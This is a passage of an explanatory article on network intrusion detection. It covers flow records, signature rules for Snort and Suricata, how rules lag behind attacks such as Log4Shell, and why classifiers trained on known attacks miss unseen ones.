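# Intrusion detection and zero-day attacks: why known-attack detectors fail and how to test them on unseen attacks

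## What an intrusion detector sees, and what counts as a new attack

Intrusion detection is the practice of watching a computer system or network for signs of attack. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as monitoring and analysing events for violations of security policy or imminent threats of violation. An intrusion detection system is software that automates this work and alerts a human operator. An intrusion prevention system can also try to block the activity.

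Many intrusion detectors depend on recorded attacks and tend to do well when those attacks recur. It is much harder to measure how they do against unrecorded attacks, because nobody can collect examples in advance. Researchers therefore use substitutes, most often by withholding some known attacks from a detector and then testing it on them. To judge what such a test measures, a reader needs to know what data the detector receives, how developers build it, and which of several meanings of "new" the test uses.

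### From packets to a flow record

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and most also carry some content, called the payload. The manual page for Zeek's *conn.log*, the connection log of an open-source network monitor, follows one small exchange in detail. A computer asks a web server for its home page. The two machines first trade short packets to open a connection, then the request goes out, the reply comes back, and both sides close. Ten packets cross the network in about a quarter of a second, and Zeek reduces them to a single log entry. Its main fields are these:

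| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 0.254 seconds |
| Server port | 80 (web traffic) |
| Packets sent / received | 6 / 4 |
| Payload bytes sent | 77 |
| Payload bytes received | 295 |
| How the connection ended | Normal close |

An entry of this kind is a flow record. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exchanging such records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a time interval and share common properties. Traditionally, these properties are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Strictly, grouping packets by these five properties captures only one direction of traffic, but Zeek and CICFlowMeter join both directions into one record. CICFlowMeter produced the features in CIC-IDS2017, one of the most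 widely used test datasets. According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (Lypa, Horyn and colleagues, 2025), it computes more than 80 statistics per flow, many of them separately for each direction.

Records from working networks are less tidy. In *Unified Host and Network Data Set*, Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017) released 89 days of flow data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the routers logged each direction separately. After the researchers paired the halves, 57% of the records for TCP, the protocol that carried the web request above, still showed no packets in one direction, mainly because the laboratory had set up its sensors to export only one direction on many routes. A detector trained on complete records from a test network would lack half of its usual evidence on these one-sided records.

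Every flow record of this kind lacks the content of the traffic. The Zeek manual prints the request next to its log entry. The request is 77 bytes of text that ask for the home page of a named site and identify the program that sent it, but the record keeps only the text's length, the number 77. Another request of the same length, answered at the same pace by a reply of the same size, would leave the same values in the table even if it carried a command meant to take over the server. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) gives the real example of server-side template injection, in which an attacker submits text that the server runs as code. Detecting this attack may be infeasible once aggregation has discarded the payload. Aggregation also discards some timing detail. Lypa and colleagues point out that the record may appear only when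 the connection closes or times out, so an alert can arrive after the attack is over.

People accept these losses mostly because there are far fewer flows than packets to process. *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection by Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a 250-megabyte capture from one institutional network held around 2 million packets but only about 15,000 flows. The other reason is encryption, which makes payload inspection impractical but leaves packet counts, sizes and durations visible.

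### Where detectors sit and what developers build them from

A network detector watches traffic, commonly at a boundary such as a firewall. A host detector runs on a single computer and can monitor its logs, running processes, file changes and configuration. The Los Alamos release contains both kinds of data from the same organisation. Its network records have 11 fields, which cover who contacted whom, when, and how much data passed. Its Windows logs list successful and failed logons and every process that starts or ends. If an attacker broke into a web server with a single request, the network record might show a short, unremarkable connection while the host log showed the server program launching a command shell.

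Most published evidence on unseen attacks nevertheless comes from network flows, because network data are easier to obtain. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that network data dominate the public datasets and that the host datasets are outdated and inaccessible.

Detectors also differ in the data they use. A signature is a rule that describes a known attack. These rules typically match byte sequences, header fields or protocol violations, according to MITRE's *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques. Snort, a popular open-source tool, compares packets with a library of such rules. Because many rules describe packet content, a signature detector usually needs the packets themselves, not just flow records.

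To build a supervised detector, a developer gathers examples labelled benign or attack, and a learning algorithm fits a boundary between the two groups, so nobody has to write the attack pattern by hand. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are a common choice for flow data. Campos describes the labels as costly, error-prone and impractical to produce at scale, especially for emerging threats.

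An anomaly detector uses only benign activity to model what is normal on a system or network. It flags whatever departs from that model, so it needs no examples of attacks, but it tends to raise alarms over rare but harmless behaviour. If an intruder is already active while the developer collects the "normal" data, the intruder's activity may also become part of the baseline.

Harang and Mell's *Micro-Signatures* describes intrusion detection as divided into signature detection and anomaly detection. Supervised detectors don't fit neatly into either category, because they learn from data, as anomaly detectors do, but depend on known attacks, as signatures do. The usual argument for machine learning in this field is that a model of normal behaviour can catch attacks that no rule describes. That argument applies to anomaly detectors, but not to a classifier trained on a fixed list of attacks.

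### Four ways an attack can be new

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system should prevent. It is called a zero-day vulnerability while the vendor and the public do not know about it, because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a zero-day attack uses an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability against a target. NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* solely by the vulnerability it exploits, which must be previously unknown and may be in hardware, firmware or software.

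Google's threat intelligence group defines a zero-day slightly differently, as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*). This definition would include a flaw the vendor already knew about and was still repairing. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and reports that the group tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures count vulnerabilities, and attackers can use a single vulnerability in many attacks.

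Both definitions depend on what vendors and the public know, regardless of what went into a particular detector. An unseen attack is one of a kind absent from a detector's rules or training data, whether or not its vulnerability is known. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, became public in 2014. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity included a Heartbleed attack when it recorded its *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* in July 2017. If an evaluator removes the Heartbleed flows from the training data, Heartbleed is an unseen attack for that detector, even though the vulnerability was already three years old when the dataset was recorded.

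Much of the research literature uses "zero-day" for more than one kind of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) found the term applied to evasive variants of known attacks and to synthetic samples generated from known attack data. Zaro uses it for attack families absent from training. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask in what way an attack is new.

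An attack may be new because it exploits a new vulnerability. In 2021 the hacking group Hafnium broke into thousands of systems through flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched in its mail server, Exchange Server. Traffic from such an attack can look normal. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) argues that in documented incidents the vulnerability was new but the behaviour was not.

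An attack may also be a new variant of a known one. One Wednesday during the CIC-IDS2017 recording, the institute ran four denial-of-service programs, which make a server unavailable: slowloris, Slowhttptest, Hulk and GoldenEye. A detector trained on only three of them would encounter the fourth as a new tool for a familiar kind of attack. Campos met this situation while trying to keep related flows together. After he merged similar tools into one class, some of the days he held out for testing contained tools that were missing from the training days. He treated the result as a conservative test of generalisation within a category.

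A new attack class differs more from known attacks than a new variant does. Suppose a detector trained only on denial of service and password guessing is tested on a port scan, in which an attacker probes many ports on a machine to learn which services answer. The scan has a different aim and produces a different pattern of connections. But whether an attack counts as a variant or a new class depends partly on how the dataset is labelled. CIC-IDS2017 gives each denial-of-service program its own label, so an evaluator who withholds only Hulk removes one labelled class but leaves three similar ones in the training data. Many evaluators therefore withhold a whole attack family, which is a group of related classes.

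Finally, a familiar attack can appear on a new network. The same password-guessing program may target the same kind of login service, but the machines, users and benign traffic around it are different. Campos trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another with shared features and labels. The classifiers transferred poorly even between closely related datasets.

An attack can be new in several of these respects at once. If a test changes both the attack and the network, an evaluator cannot tell which change caused the detector to fail. Zaro's design keeps the network and the feature extraction method fixed and varies only whether the attack family appeared in training.

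### Counting detections and false alarms

Scoring a detector comes down to counting. Suppose an evaluator runs one on 1,000 attack flows and 100,000 benign flows, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack flows** | 900 | 100 |
| **Benign flows** | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attack flows that the detector flags, which in this example is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Most detectors give each flow a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, another common measure, summarises performance across all thresholds.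 Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the false alarms in this example outnumber the true ones, because there are 100 times as many benign flows as attack flows.

A score that pools the two rows can hide a complete failure. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained two tree-based classifiers without any infiltration or botnet traffic, then tested them on data that included 157 botnet flows and two infiltration flows. The classifiers flagged none of these attack flows. Their weighted F1, an overall score that counts each class in proportion to its size, still stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign.

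### Known attacks and unseen ones

An in-distribution test uses new examples of the attack classes in the training data. For example, the detector learns from some port scans, and the evaluator tests it on others. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. In work on unseen attacks, the difference is usually the attack class, but it can also be the network or the recording date. A result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which of these differs.

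Most published scores for intrusion detectors come from in-distribution tests, and many are close to perfect. An evaluator needs to know whether these scores predict how well a detector will catch unseen attacks. Zaro tested the same four models on both known and unseen attacks, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and setting each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. On attack families present in training, all four detected at least 99.9% of the attack flows. When they were retrained without the family under test, their average detection rates ranged from 22.8% to 76.2%.

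## Why signature rules miss new attacks, and when they catch them

A signature is the easiest kind of detector to examine, because anyone can read a rule and work out what traffic will trigger it. *Writing Snort Rules*, by Snort's creator, Roesch, divides a rule into two parts. The header gives the action, the protocol, and the addresses and ports on each side. The options specify the alert message and what to inspect inside the packet. Suricata, another widely used open-source detector, has a very similar syntax.

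### What must be true for a rule to fire

Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, compare two short Suricata rules for the same problem. PHP, a common programming language for websites, has a function called phpinfo that prints a page listing the server's software and settings. If outsiders can open that page, an attacker can use it to plan a break-in. The weaker rule has these parts:

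| Part of the rule | Condition or effect |
|---|---|
| `alert` | Raise an alert without blocking anything |
| `http` | The traffic must be web traffic |
| `$EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any` | The source must be outside the defended network and the destination inside it, on any port |
| `flow:to_server` | The data must be travelling from client to server |
| `http.request_line` with `content:"/phpinfo."` | The first line of the request must contain exactly these characters |
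| `msg` | Text for the analyst, with no effect on matching |

The rule fires only when all its conditions hold. A plain request for a page named phpinfo.php satisfies them. If the attacker encodes the address, or the site's owner calls the function from a page named test.php, the characters never appear in the request and the rule does not fire. The rule also fires on requests to servers that have no such page, so some of its alerts are for failed attempts.

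The better rule inspects the server's reply. It looks for the word "phpinfo" within 20 bytes of the start of the page's title, in data leaving the defended network. It therefore triggers whatever the page's address is, but only when the server has disclosed the information. Teuwen and colleagues scored both rules with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Across all their test recordings, the better rule scored a perfect 1.0 and the weaker one 0.56.

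### From disclosure to a deployed rule

Somebody has to know about an attack before they can write a rule for it. The work usually starts when a vulnerability becomes public and receives an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. A rule writer obtains or builds an example of the attack, looks for features that benign traffic lacks, and tests a draft rule on recorded attacks and ordinary traffic before releasing it. Until an organisation installs the update, its detector has no rule made for that attack, although an older rule may happen to match.

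In a zero-day attack, the unprotected period starts when someone first uses the flaw, before it is disclosed. Jibunoh and colleagues cite an average of 312 days from an early study of only 18 vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011.

In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) studied attacks around the time vulnerabilities are disclosed. They kept about 300 cloud servers running at any time, replacing each after around ten minutes with a new one at another address. The servers accepted every connection and recorded the data they received. The researchers then ran Cisco's commercial Snort rules over two years of recordings, including traffic older than the rules, and found attacks on 63 newly published vulnerabilities.

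Only eight of the 63 vulnerabilities (13%) had a rule before they became public, and an affiliate of the rule vendor had discovered five of those eight. For 56%, a rule existed before the first recorded attack. When the attack came first, the rule often followed within a few days. Pauley and colleagues calculated that 65% would have had a rule before the first attack if rule vendors had received advance notice, so that rules released within 30 days of the vulnerability's publication had come out on the day of publication instead.

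Signature rules do much better when individual attack events are counted. About 95% of the 146,000 events occurred after a rule was available, because attackers keep using a vulnerability for months or years. But this method favours the rules, because it counts an event only if some Snort rule eventually matched it and assumes that every user installs new rules immediately. Non-commercial users receive Cisco's rules 30 days late, and half of the unprotected events fell within 30 days of publication.

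Rules for server logs show a similar delay. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 vulnerabilities, 37 of which received a rule from one of three major publishers of log rules. For 33 of those 37, working exploit code in Python was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. Attackers may not need to wait for published code. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, says that AI systems can produce a working exploit for a published vulnerability in 10 to 15 minutes, for $1 to $3 per attempt.

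### The Log4Shell rules

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) is a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs use. An attacker could send text that caused an affected program to download and run the attacker's code. Security researchers reported the flaw in November 2021, and it became public in December. Pauley and colleagues cite reports of small-scale attacks before the official announcement, shortly after proposed code changes appeared in the project's public repository.

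Cisco released 15 Snort rules for it in five groups. The last column below compares each group with the first attack in the recordings that Pauley and colleagues attributed to one of its rules.

| Release after publication | Rules | What the rules covered | First recorded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 7 | Basic forms, in several parts of a web request | From 6 hours before the rule to 105 days after it |
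| 17 hours | 2 | A disguised form, in web headers | 8 to 11 days after |
| 1 day 15 hours | 4 | Another disguise, in several parts of a web request | 5 to 137 days after |
| 3 days 11 hours | 1 | Email traffic, with irrelevant text added | 3 days 8 hours before |
| 90 days 3 hours | 1 | An unusual part of a web request | 88 days 22 hours before |

Nine hours is fast, and 12 of the 15 rules came out before the first recorded attack that matched them. But the recordings contain web and email attacks from about three hours after publication, and the email form had no rule for another three days. The last form in the table appeared just over a day after publication and went without a rule for almost three months. If the 30-day delay for non-commercial users had applied to every rule, only two of the 15 would have come out before the attacks they matched.

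An organisation could therefore have had a rule for Log4Shell on the first day and still missed much of what attackers sent. Because so many programs include Log4j, malicious text could reach it by many routes, and some programs decoded the text on the way. The early rules covered the routes and disguises their writers knew about. Pauley and colleagues see this as a general limit of signatures, since a rule broad enough to cover every route may also match harmless traffic.

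### Why some rules catch attacks written later

Whether a rule catches a later attack depends largely on what the rule describes. An old Snort rule reproduced in *NIDS Monitoring* describes a single exploit for Samba, a file-sharing program. The rule requires a fixed sequence of 12 bytes from that exploit in traffic to port 139, which file-sharing software uses. An attack on the same flaw with different code would not trigger it.

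Cisco Talos, which writes Snort's official rules, gives an example of a rule that describes a vulnerability rather than a particular exploit. SecurityGateway, an email security product, had a flaw that attackers could trigger with an overlong username. The rule fires if at least 450 bytes follow the text "username=" and none of the first 450 is a character that would end the field. Any exploit of this flaw has to send an overlong username, whatever code it carries, so the rule can catch exploits written after its release. Real usernames are very unlikely to set it off.

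Many vulnerabilities have no condition this simple. Cisco Talos wrote 114 rules for one of them, to try to cover each way of reaching the vulnerable field. A single rule could have matched the basic elements of the attack, but these also appear in ordinary printing and file transfers.

Shoaib and colleagues tested how well a rule made from one exploit catches another exploit for the same vulnerability. Their system, Encore, analyses public exploit code without running it and produces detection rules for server logs. The rules detected attacks carried out with other people's code for 43 of the 45 vulnerabilities. Much of this success is because different exploits have to send requests to the same vulnerable part of a website. Legitimate visitors may request the same page, however, so such rules can cause false alarms. Rules matched something more specific, such as part of the malicious payload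 or an action on the server, for only 12 vulnerabilities. These stricter rules raised no alerts on 27,081 requests from legitimate use and automated crawling.

Other rules describe a technique that many attacks share, rather than a particular vulnerability. In a guide to choosing rules, Cisco Talos mentions a deliberately broad rule for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver malicious code to its visitors. According to the guide, this rule is relatively likely to raise false alarms, while a precise rule for the flaw exploited by the Conficker computer worm should raise almost none.

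Generic rules can also describe what happens after a break-in, so they don't depend on how the attacker got in. One example in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) fires when a computer inside the network requests a program with a very short filename, as some malware does. Because this behavior is so broad, the full rule needs numerous exceptions for common antivirus software. Defenders can also list internet addresses and domains that attackers are known to use. Such a list could expose a zero-day attack launched from a known server, but *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) points out that its coverage declines as attackers move to new ones.

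| What the rule describes | New exploit for a known vulnerability | Exploit for an undisclosed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit's code | Misses it unless the attacker reuses the code | Misses it unless the attacker reuses the code |
| The condition that triggers a vulnerability | Usually catches it | Misses it unless the new flaw has the same trigger |
| A common technique or after-effect | Catches it if the technique or after-effect recurs | Catches it if the technique or after-effect recurs |

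The last row matters because, as Jibunoh and colleagues found, real zero-day attacks tend to combine a new vulnerability with familiar behaviour. Pauley and colleagues found an example in their traffic recordings. In 2022 a serious flaw became public in Confluence, a program for sharing documents within an organisation, and Cisco released a rule for it 23 hours later. When the researchers applied the rule to older traffic, it matched attacks from March 2021, when their recordings began. The senders don't seem to have known about the flaw. They were trying a general method of injecting commands that would also have worked on Confluence. A generic rule for that method could have caught a working attack on the flaw more than a year before anyone disclosed it.

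In *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a mailing-list message from the team behind Snort's official rules, Esler (2013) says the team "quite often" came across a vulnerability that an existing rule already covered. They called this prior coverage and added the new reference to the old rule.

### Can signatures detect zero-day attacks?

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the common claim that signature systems cannot detect zero-day attacks by running 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Of these, 183 were newer than the rules, while the other 173 were, in theory, already known when the rules were written. Snort detected a mean of 17% of the newer attacks and 54% of the known ones.

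The 17% must have come from rules written for other purposes, which matched familiar parts of the new attacks. Some of the newer attacks that Snort caught requested files or commands already known to be sensitive. Others interacted with a login mechanism or contained long runs of instructions that do nothing, which exploit writers often place before their code.

Holm then looked at how Snort had detected the newer attacks, how prone the responsible rules were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them. This led to a more conservative estimate of 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183 attacks, which allows for alerts that an operator could not rely on. The 17% figure, about 31 attacks, counts every newer attack that raised an alert. Signatures can therefore detect such attacks, but an organisation that relied on these rules would have missed most of them.

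The rules also missed nearly half of the known attacks, which they could in principle have covered, so novelty can't be the only reason for a miss. The two groups contained different attacks, so some of the gap between 17% and 54% may reflect differences other than age.

Testing an old rule set on attacks newer than the rules is a held-out test by date. The rule set takes the place of training data, and its release date separates known attacks from unseen ones. The newer attacks were not zero-day attacks in NIST's sense, since they were already available to a researcher. But the rule writers could not have studied them, so this test imitates real novelty more closely than withholding an old attack class does.

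Teuwen and colleagues ran a more recent test that also used age, but on new forms of known attacks. They asked 60 people, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, to write Suricata rules. Participants saw only the oldest or most common examples of each attack, and the hidden tests used newer, rarer or more complex ones. The table averages results across the visible and hidden tests combined.

| Task | Recall | Precision |
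|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a phpinfo page | 51% | 88% |
| Malicious download after a spam email | 37% | 96% |
| Malware that gives an attacker remote control | 52% | 94% |

The rules were usually right when they fired, but they missed about half of the attacks or more. Skill doesn't seem to explain this, since participants' previous experience had no significant effect on the quality of their rules. Their average recall, including an easy warm-up task, was 59%, compared with 65% for three professionals. Public rules from Emerging Threats, a large community rule set, reached 67% on the remote-control malware and only 25% on the malicious download. Once their rules had passed the visible tests, most participants also failed to improve consistently on the hidden examples. They had little way of knowing which features would change.

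*Detecting Zero-days with SnortML*, from Snort's maintainer Cisco, describes a machine-learning component that runs alongside signatures because signatures may miss unknown variants of known vulnerabilities. Cisco calls such exploits "zero-day variants", even though the vulnerability is no longer a zero-day.

### Rules written by language models

Writing rules faster would shorten the unprotected interval, and language models are an obvious candidate for the job. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) fine-tunes an existing language model on a collection of detection rules. The collection contains about 150,000 network rules from sources including Snort, Suricata and Emerging Threats, and 50,000 rules that match patterns in files and payloads. An analyst gives the system a description of a threat and some sample payloads, and the model drafts a rule. The system tests the draft on malicious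 and benign traffic and returns it to the model for revision until the results are good enough. It then checks the syntax, logic and false alarms once more.

Hadi and colleagues tested detection of "unseen" attacks on held-out recordings from Malware Traffic Analysis, a public archive of malware traffic. The detection rate rose from about 45% at baseline to 87.4% in the final system, while the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives the final detection rate for unseen attacks as 88.4%, and its figure for known attacks also varies, between 98.2% and 94.2%. None of its tables reports detection of unseen attacks, so the correct final rate for them is unclear.

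What the test measured matters more than one percentage point. The baseline appears to be the language model before the extra training, so the 45% is weak evidence of how an ordinary Snort rule set would perform and is not comparable with Holm's 17%. It is also unclear how new the attacks were. Hadi and colleagues divided their rules into training and test sets with a similar mix of sources and attack techniques, but they do not describe separating them by date or malware family. The training rules could therefore include some for the same malware that appears in the recordings.

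The system writes rules from sample payloads, and Hadi and colleagues do not make clear whether it received samples from the held-out recordings. If it did, the test measured how well the system responds to a new attack that someone has already captured. That ability could replace days of manual work, but the test would not show that rules already in place can detect an attack nobody has noticed.

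On 1 March 2024, Shoaib and colleagues froze the central component of Encore, a map from programming commands to the traces they leave in logs. Ten of their 45 vulnerabilities became public after that date, and Encore's rules found nine of them. But Encore needed public exploit code for each one, so defenders could begin looking for an attack only once that code appeared.

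## Why a classifier trained on known attacks misses new ones

A supervised detector can catch some attacks that a signature matching fixed bytes would miss, because an attack can differ in detail from every training example and still fall on the attack side of the detector's learned boundary. But a new kind of attack often falls on the benign side, largely because training measures performance only on the attacks in the data.

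### What training rewards

The most common approach, according to Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, is to train a neural network to minimise a quantity called binary cross-entropy. Suppose there are $N$ training flows. The label $y_i$ is 1 if flow $i$ is an attack and 0 if it is benign, and $p_i$ is the model's estimate of the probability that it is an attack. The loss is then

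$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

For an attack flow, only the first term inside the brackets counts. If the model gives that flow a 99% probability of being an attack, the flow adds about 0.01 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6. A benign flow adds more the higher its estimated probability of being an attack. Training adjusts the model in small steps to lower the average, which pushes the estimated probability of attack towards 1 for known attacks and towards 0 for benign flows.

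The training loss is a sum over the flows in the training set. If that set contains no password-guessing attacks, two models with the same outputs on it have the same loss, even if one would flag every such attack and the other would flag none. Random forests instead choose splits by how mixed the labels remain on each side, but they also calculate this from the training flows alone.

In 2001, Fan, Miller and colleagues pointed out in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions* that learning algorithms usually draw only the boundaries they need to separate the known classes. Designers limit the boundaries deliberately to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so tightly that it tends to fail on new examples of the same classes.

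### A boundary drawn on packet rate

Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the number of packets a host sends per second. In the training data, benign hosts send at most 200 and the known attacks, which are all floods, send at least 1,000. Any threshold between 200 and 1,000 separates the two groups perfectly. The table shows how three such thresholds classify attacks that were not in the training data.

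| Unseen attack | Packets per second | Cut at 300 | Cut at 600 | Cut at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of flood | 5,000 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Slower flood | 500 | Attack | Benign | Benign |
| Password guessing | 3 | Benign | Benign | Benign |

The detector catches the new flood and misses the password guessing no matter where the boundary lies. Whether it catches the slower flood depends on the boundary's exact position, which the training data do not determine. Training places the boundary to separate benign hosts from known floods, so a classifier catches an unseen attack only if the attack happens to fall on the same side as those floods.

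Recording a feature that would expose the password guessing may not help. Suppose the data also include login attempts per minute. Benign hosts make up to five, floods make none, and the password guesser makes 60. Packet rate already separates the training data, so a decision tree gains no accuracy there by using the login count. A model that adds up weighted features could do worse. Only benign hosts attempt logins in its training data, so it may learn to count each attempt as evidence that traffic is benign. It would then rate the password guesser as more benign than any real user.

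In *Detecting Known and Novel Network Intrusions*, Bouzida and Cuppens tested a decision tree built from attacks recorded in 1998 on newer attacks. These were floods from Trinoo, TFN and TFN2K, tools that attackers used in 2000, and the Slammer worm of 2003. They expected the tree to mark this traffic as new, but it labelled all of it as denial of service because the traffic had the same form as the older floods. This is a good result for an operator, although the tree did not recognise that the attacks were new.

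Zaro provides more systematic evidence that distance from the known attacks matters. He altered flows from known attacks to try to evade four detectors, changing only features an attacker could influence and at most roughly doubling the value of a typical feature. The detectors still flagged between 90.9% and 99.7% of the flows under the most damaging alterations. The altered flows remained close to the original attacks. All four detectors did much worse on attack families absent from training, and Zaro concludes that resistance to altered attacks is not evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

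### The hidden assumption

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising cross-entropy gives an estimate of how likely a flow is to be an attack, given its features and given that it belongs to a class in the training data. An operator needs the probability without that last condition. To use one in place of the other is to assume that

$$P(\text{attack}\mid x,\ \text{known class}) = P(\text{attack}\mid x)$$

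where $x$ stands for the flow's features. Wilkie and colleagues describe this as an assumed symmetry between known and zero-day attacks, and state that it does not hold in practice.

Counting flows shows why. Among the flows with some particular set of features, let $B$ be the number of benign flows that the detector will meet in use, $K$ the number from known attacks and $U$ the number from unseen attacks. Even if the training data match this traffic in every other respect, they contain no unseen attacks. The learned probability and the true one are therefore

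$$\frac{K}{B+K} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{K+U}{B+K+U}$$

The learned probability that a flow with certain features is an attack equals the true probability if no unseen attacks have those features. The two are also equal if known attacks have the features and benign traffic never does, as with the new flood at 5,000 packets per second. Otherwise, the learned probability is too low. For example, suppose a pattern of rapid logins appears in ten benign flows, no known attacks, and 500 flows from an unseen password-guessing attack. The classifier learns a probability of zero, but the true probability is 500 out of 510, or 98%.

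If neither benign traffic nor known attacks in the training data have the features in question, the learned fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The classifier's output then depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates from the training data.

The closed-world assumption is that all traffic a detector processes in use belongs to a class in its training data. Classifiers that name the type of attack also rely on this assumption. If one is trained only on benign traffic, floods and port scans, its three probabilities must add up to 100%, so it has to give password guessing one of those three labels. Standard tests have tended to hide this problem. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) notes that most evaluations included only classes seen during training, so the assumption was true in testing even if it would be false in use. Researchers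 have since proposed training methods that relax the assumption.

### Why two models can disagree about the same traffic

A decision tree divides the possible flows into boxes and gives each box a fixed output. If the highest cut is at 600 packets per second, a host sending 1,001 gets the same output as one sending ten million. Some algorithms convert the tree into a list of rules, and a flow may match none of them. It then gets a default label, which Fan and colleagues say is often the most common class among the training examples that no rule covers. In intrusion data this can easily be the benign class.

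A neural network's output changes gradually with the features, without such boxes, and the trend it learned continues into regions where it had no training data. A feature that hardly mattered during training can therefore dominate the result when an unseen attack gives it an extreme value, as the 60 login attempts did in the example above.

In a random forest, each tree learns from a random sample of the training flows and considers only some of the features at each split. Some trees may therefore use the login count, for example, instead of the feature that best separates known attacks from normal traffic. Those trees might vote to flag an unseen attack that a single decision tree would have missed.

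When Zaro withheld the denial-of-service family from training, his two tree-based models caught nearly all of its flows, while his two neural networks missed nearly all of them. His experiment doesn't establish the cause, because the networks differed from the trees in structure and also received their features on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the very high values that a flood can produce. This scaling has little effect on a tree because each split depends only on the order of the values.

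Retraining the same model can change which new attacks it detects. Zaro trained each model five times, varying the random selection of training flows and the model's initialization. For several attack families, detection was close to all or nothing, depending on the run. One network caught most of the withheld botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. All five versions were nearly perfect on known attacks, so an evaluator looking only at those scores would have had no reason to choose the one that caught the botnet flows.

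It is tempting to think that a model would at least be unsure about traffic unlike anything in its training data. Often it is not. One smooth model that fits the packet-rate data is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-600)/100}}$$

where $r$ is the number of packets per second. It is least certain at 600, where $p$ is exactly one half. A benign host sending 200 gets a probability of 1.8%. The password guesser, at three packets per second, gets 0.3%, so the model is more confident that the attack is harmless than it is about some of its own benign training examples. Its confidence reflects distance from the cut, and the password guesser happens to be a long way from the cut on the wrong side. An operator who investigated only uncertain cases would never look at it.

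### Shortcuts in the training data

The boundary may instead depend on an incidental difference between the training classes that will not hold elsewhere, rather than on anything that defines a flood attack. This is called shortcut learning.

Every internet packet carries a counter called time to live, which the sender's operating system sets and each router reduces by one. Suppose researchers launched all the floods in the example from one machine, whose packets arrive with a value of 61, and benign packets always arrive with other values. Checking for 61 then fits the training data as well as any threshold on packet rate, so training doesn't penalize the detector for relying on it. If someone launches the same flood from a different machine, the detector may miss it.

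A shortcut can also make a detector look better at catching new attacks than it is. If the researchers record password guessing from the same machine, the password-guessing packets also arrive with the value 61, so a detector that was not trained on password guessing still flags all of them. Laboratory recordings often use only a few attacking machines, so withholding an attack class from training does not remove this clue. The traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated for US defence research in the late 1990s seems to have contained similar artefacts that let a detector find some new attacks with an artificially low false-alarm rate.

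Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to look for such problems. Trustee produces a small decision tree that closely imitates a trained model, and a person can read the tree to see which features drive the decisions. The researchers used it on a neural network that seemed very good at recognising traffic from virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's connection, and found that the model relied on traces of how the recordings had been made. They also examined a random forest that detected Heartbleed in CIC-IDS2017. It had learned how that particular attack was run, and it failed on fresh Heartbleed traffic that they generated in a different way. A model can easily make this mistake with Heartbleed, because only 11 distinct flows of it remained in the corrected dataset after Zaro's cleaning.

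Evaluators can remove the most obvious shortcuts before training. Zaro dropped addresses, ports and timestamps, which could have identified the attacker's machine or the hour of the attack. Subtler traces are harder to remove. An attack tool may send packets of a characteristic size or at characteristic intervals, but a flow-based detector is supposed to use packet size and timing. Shortcuts may be one reason Campos's classifiers transferred so poorly between closely related datasets, but the benign traffic also changed, so they may not be the only reason.

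### What went wrong on the KDD 1999 test attacks

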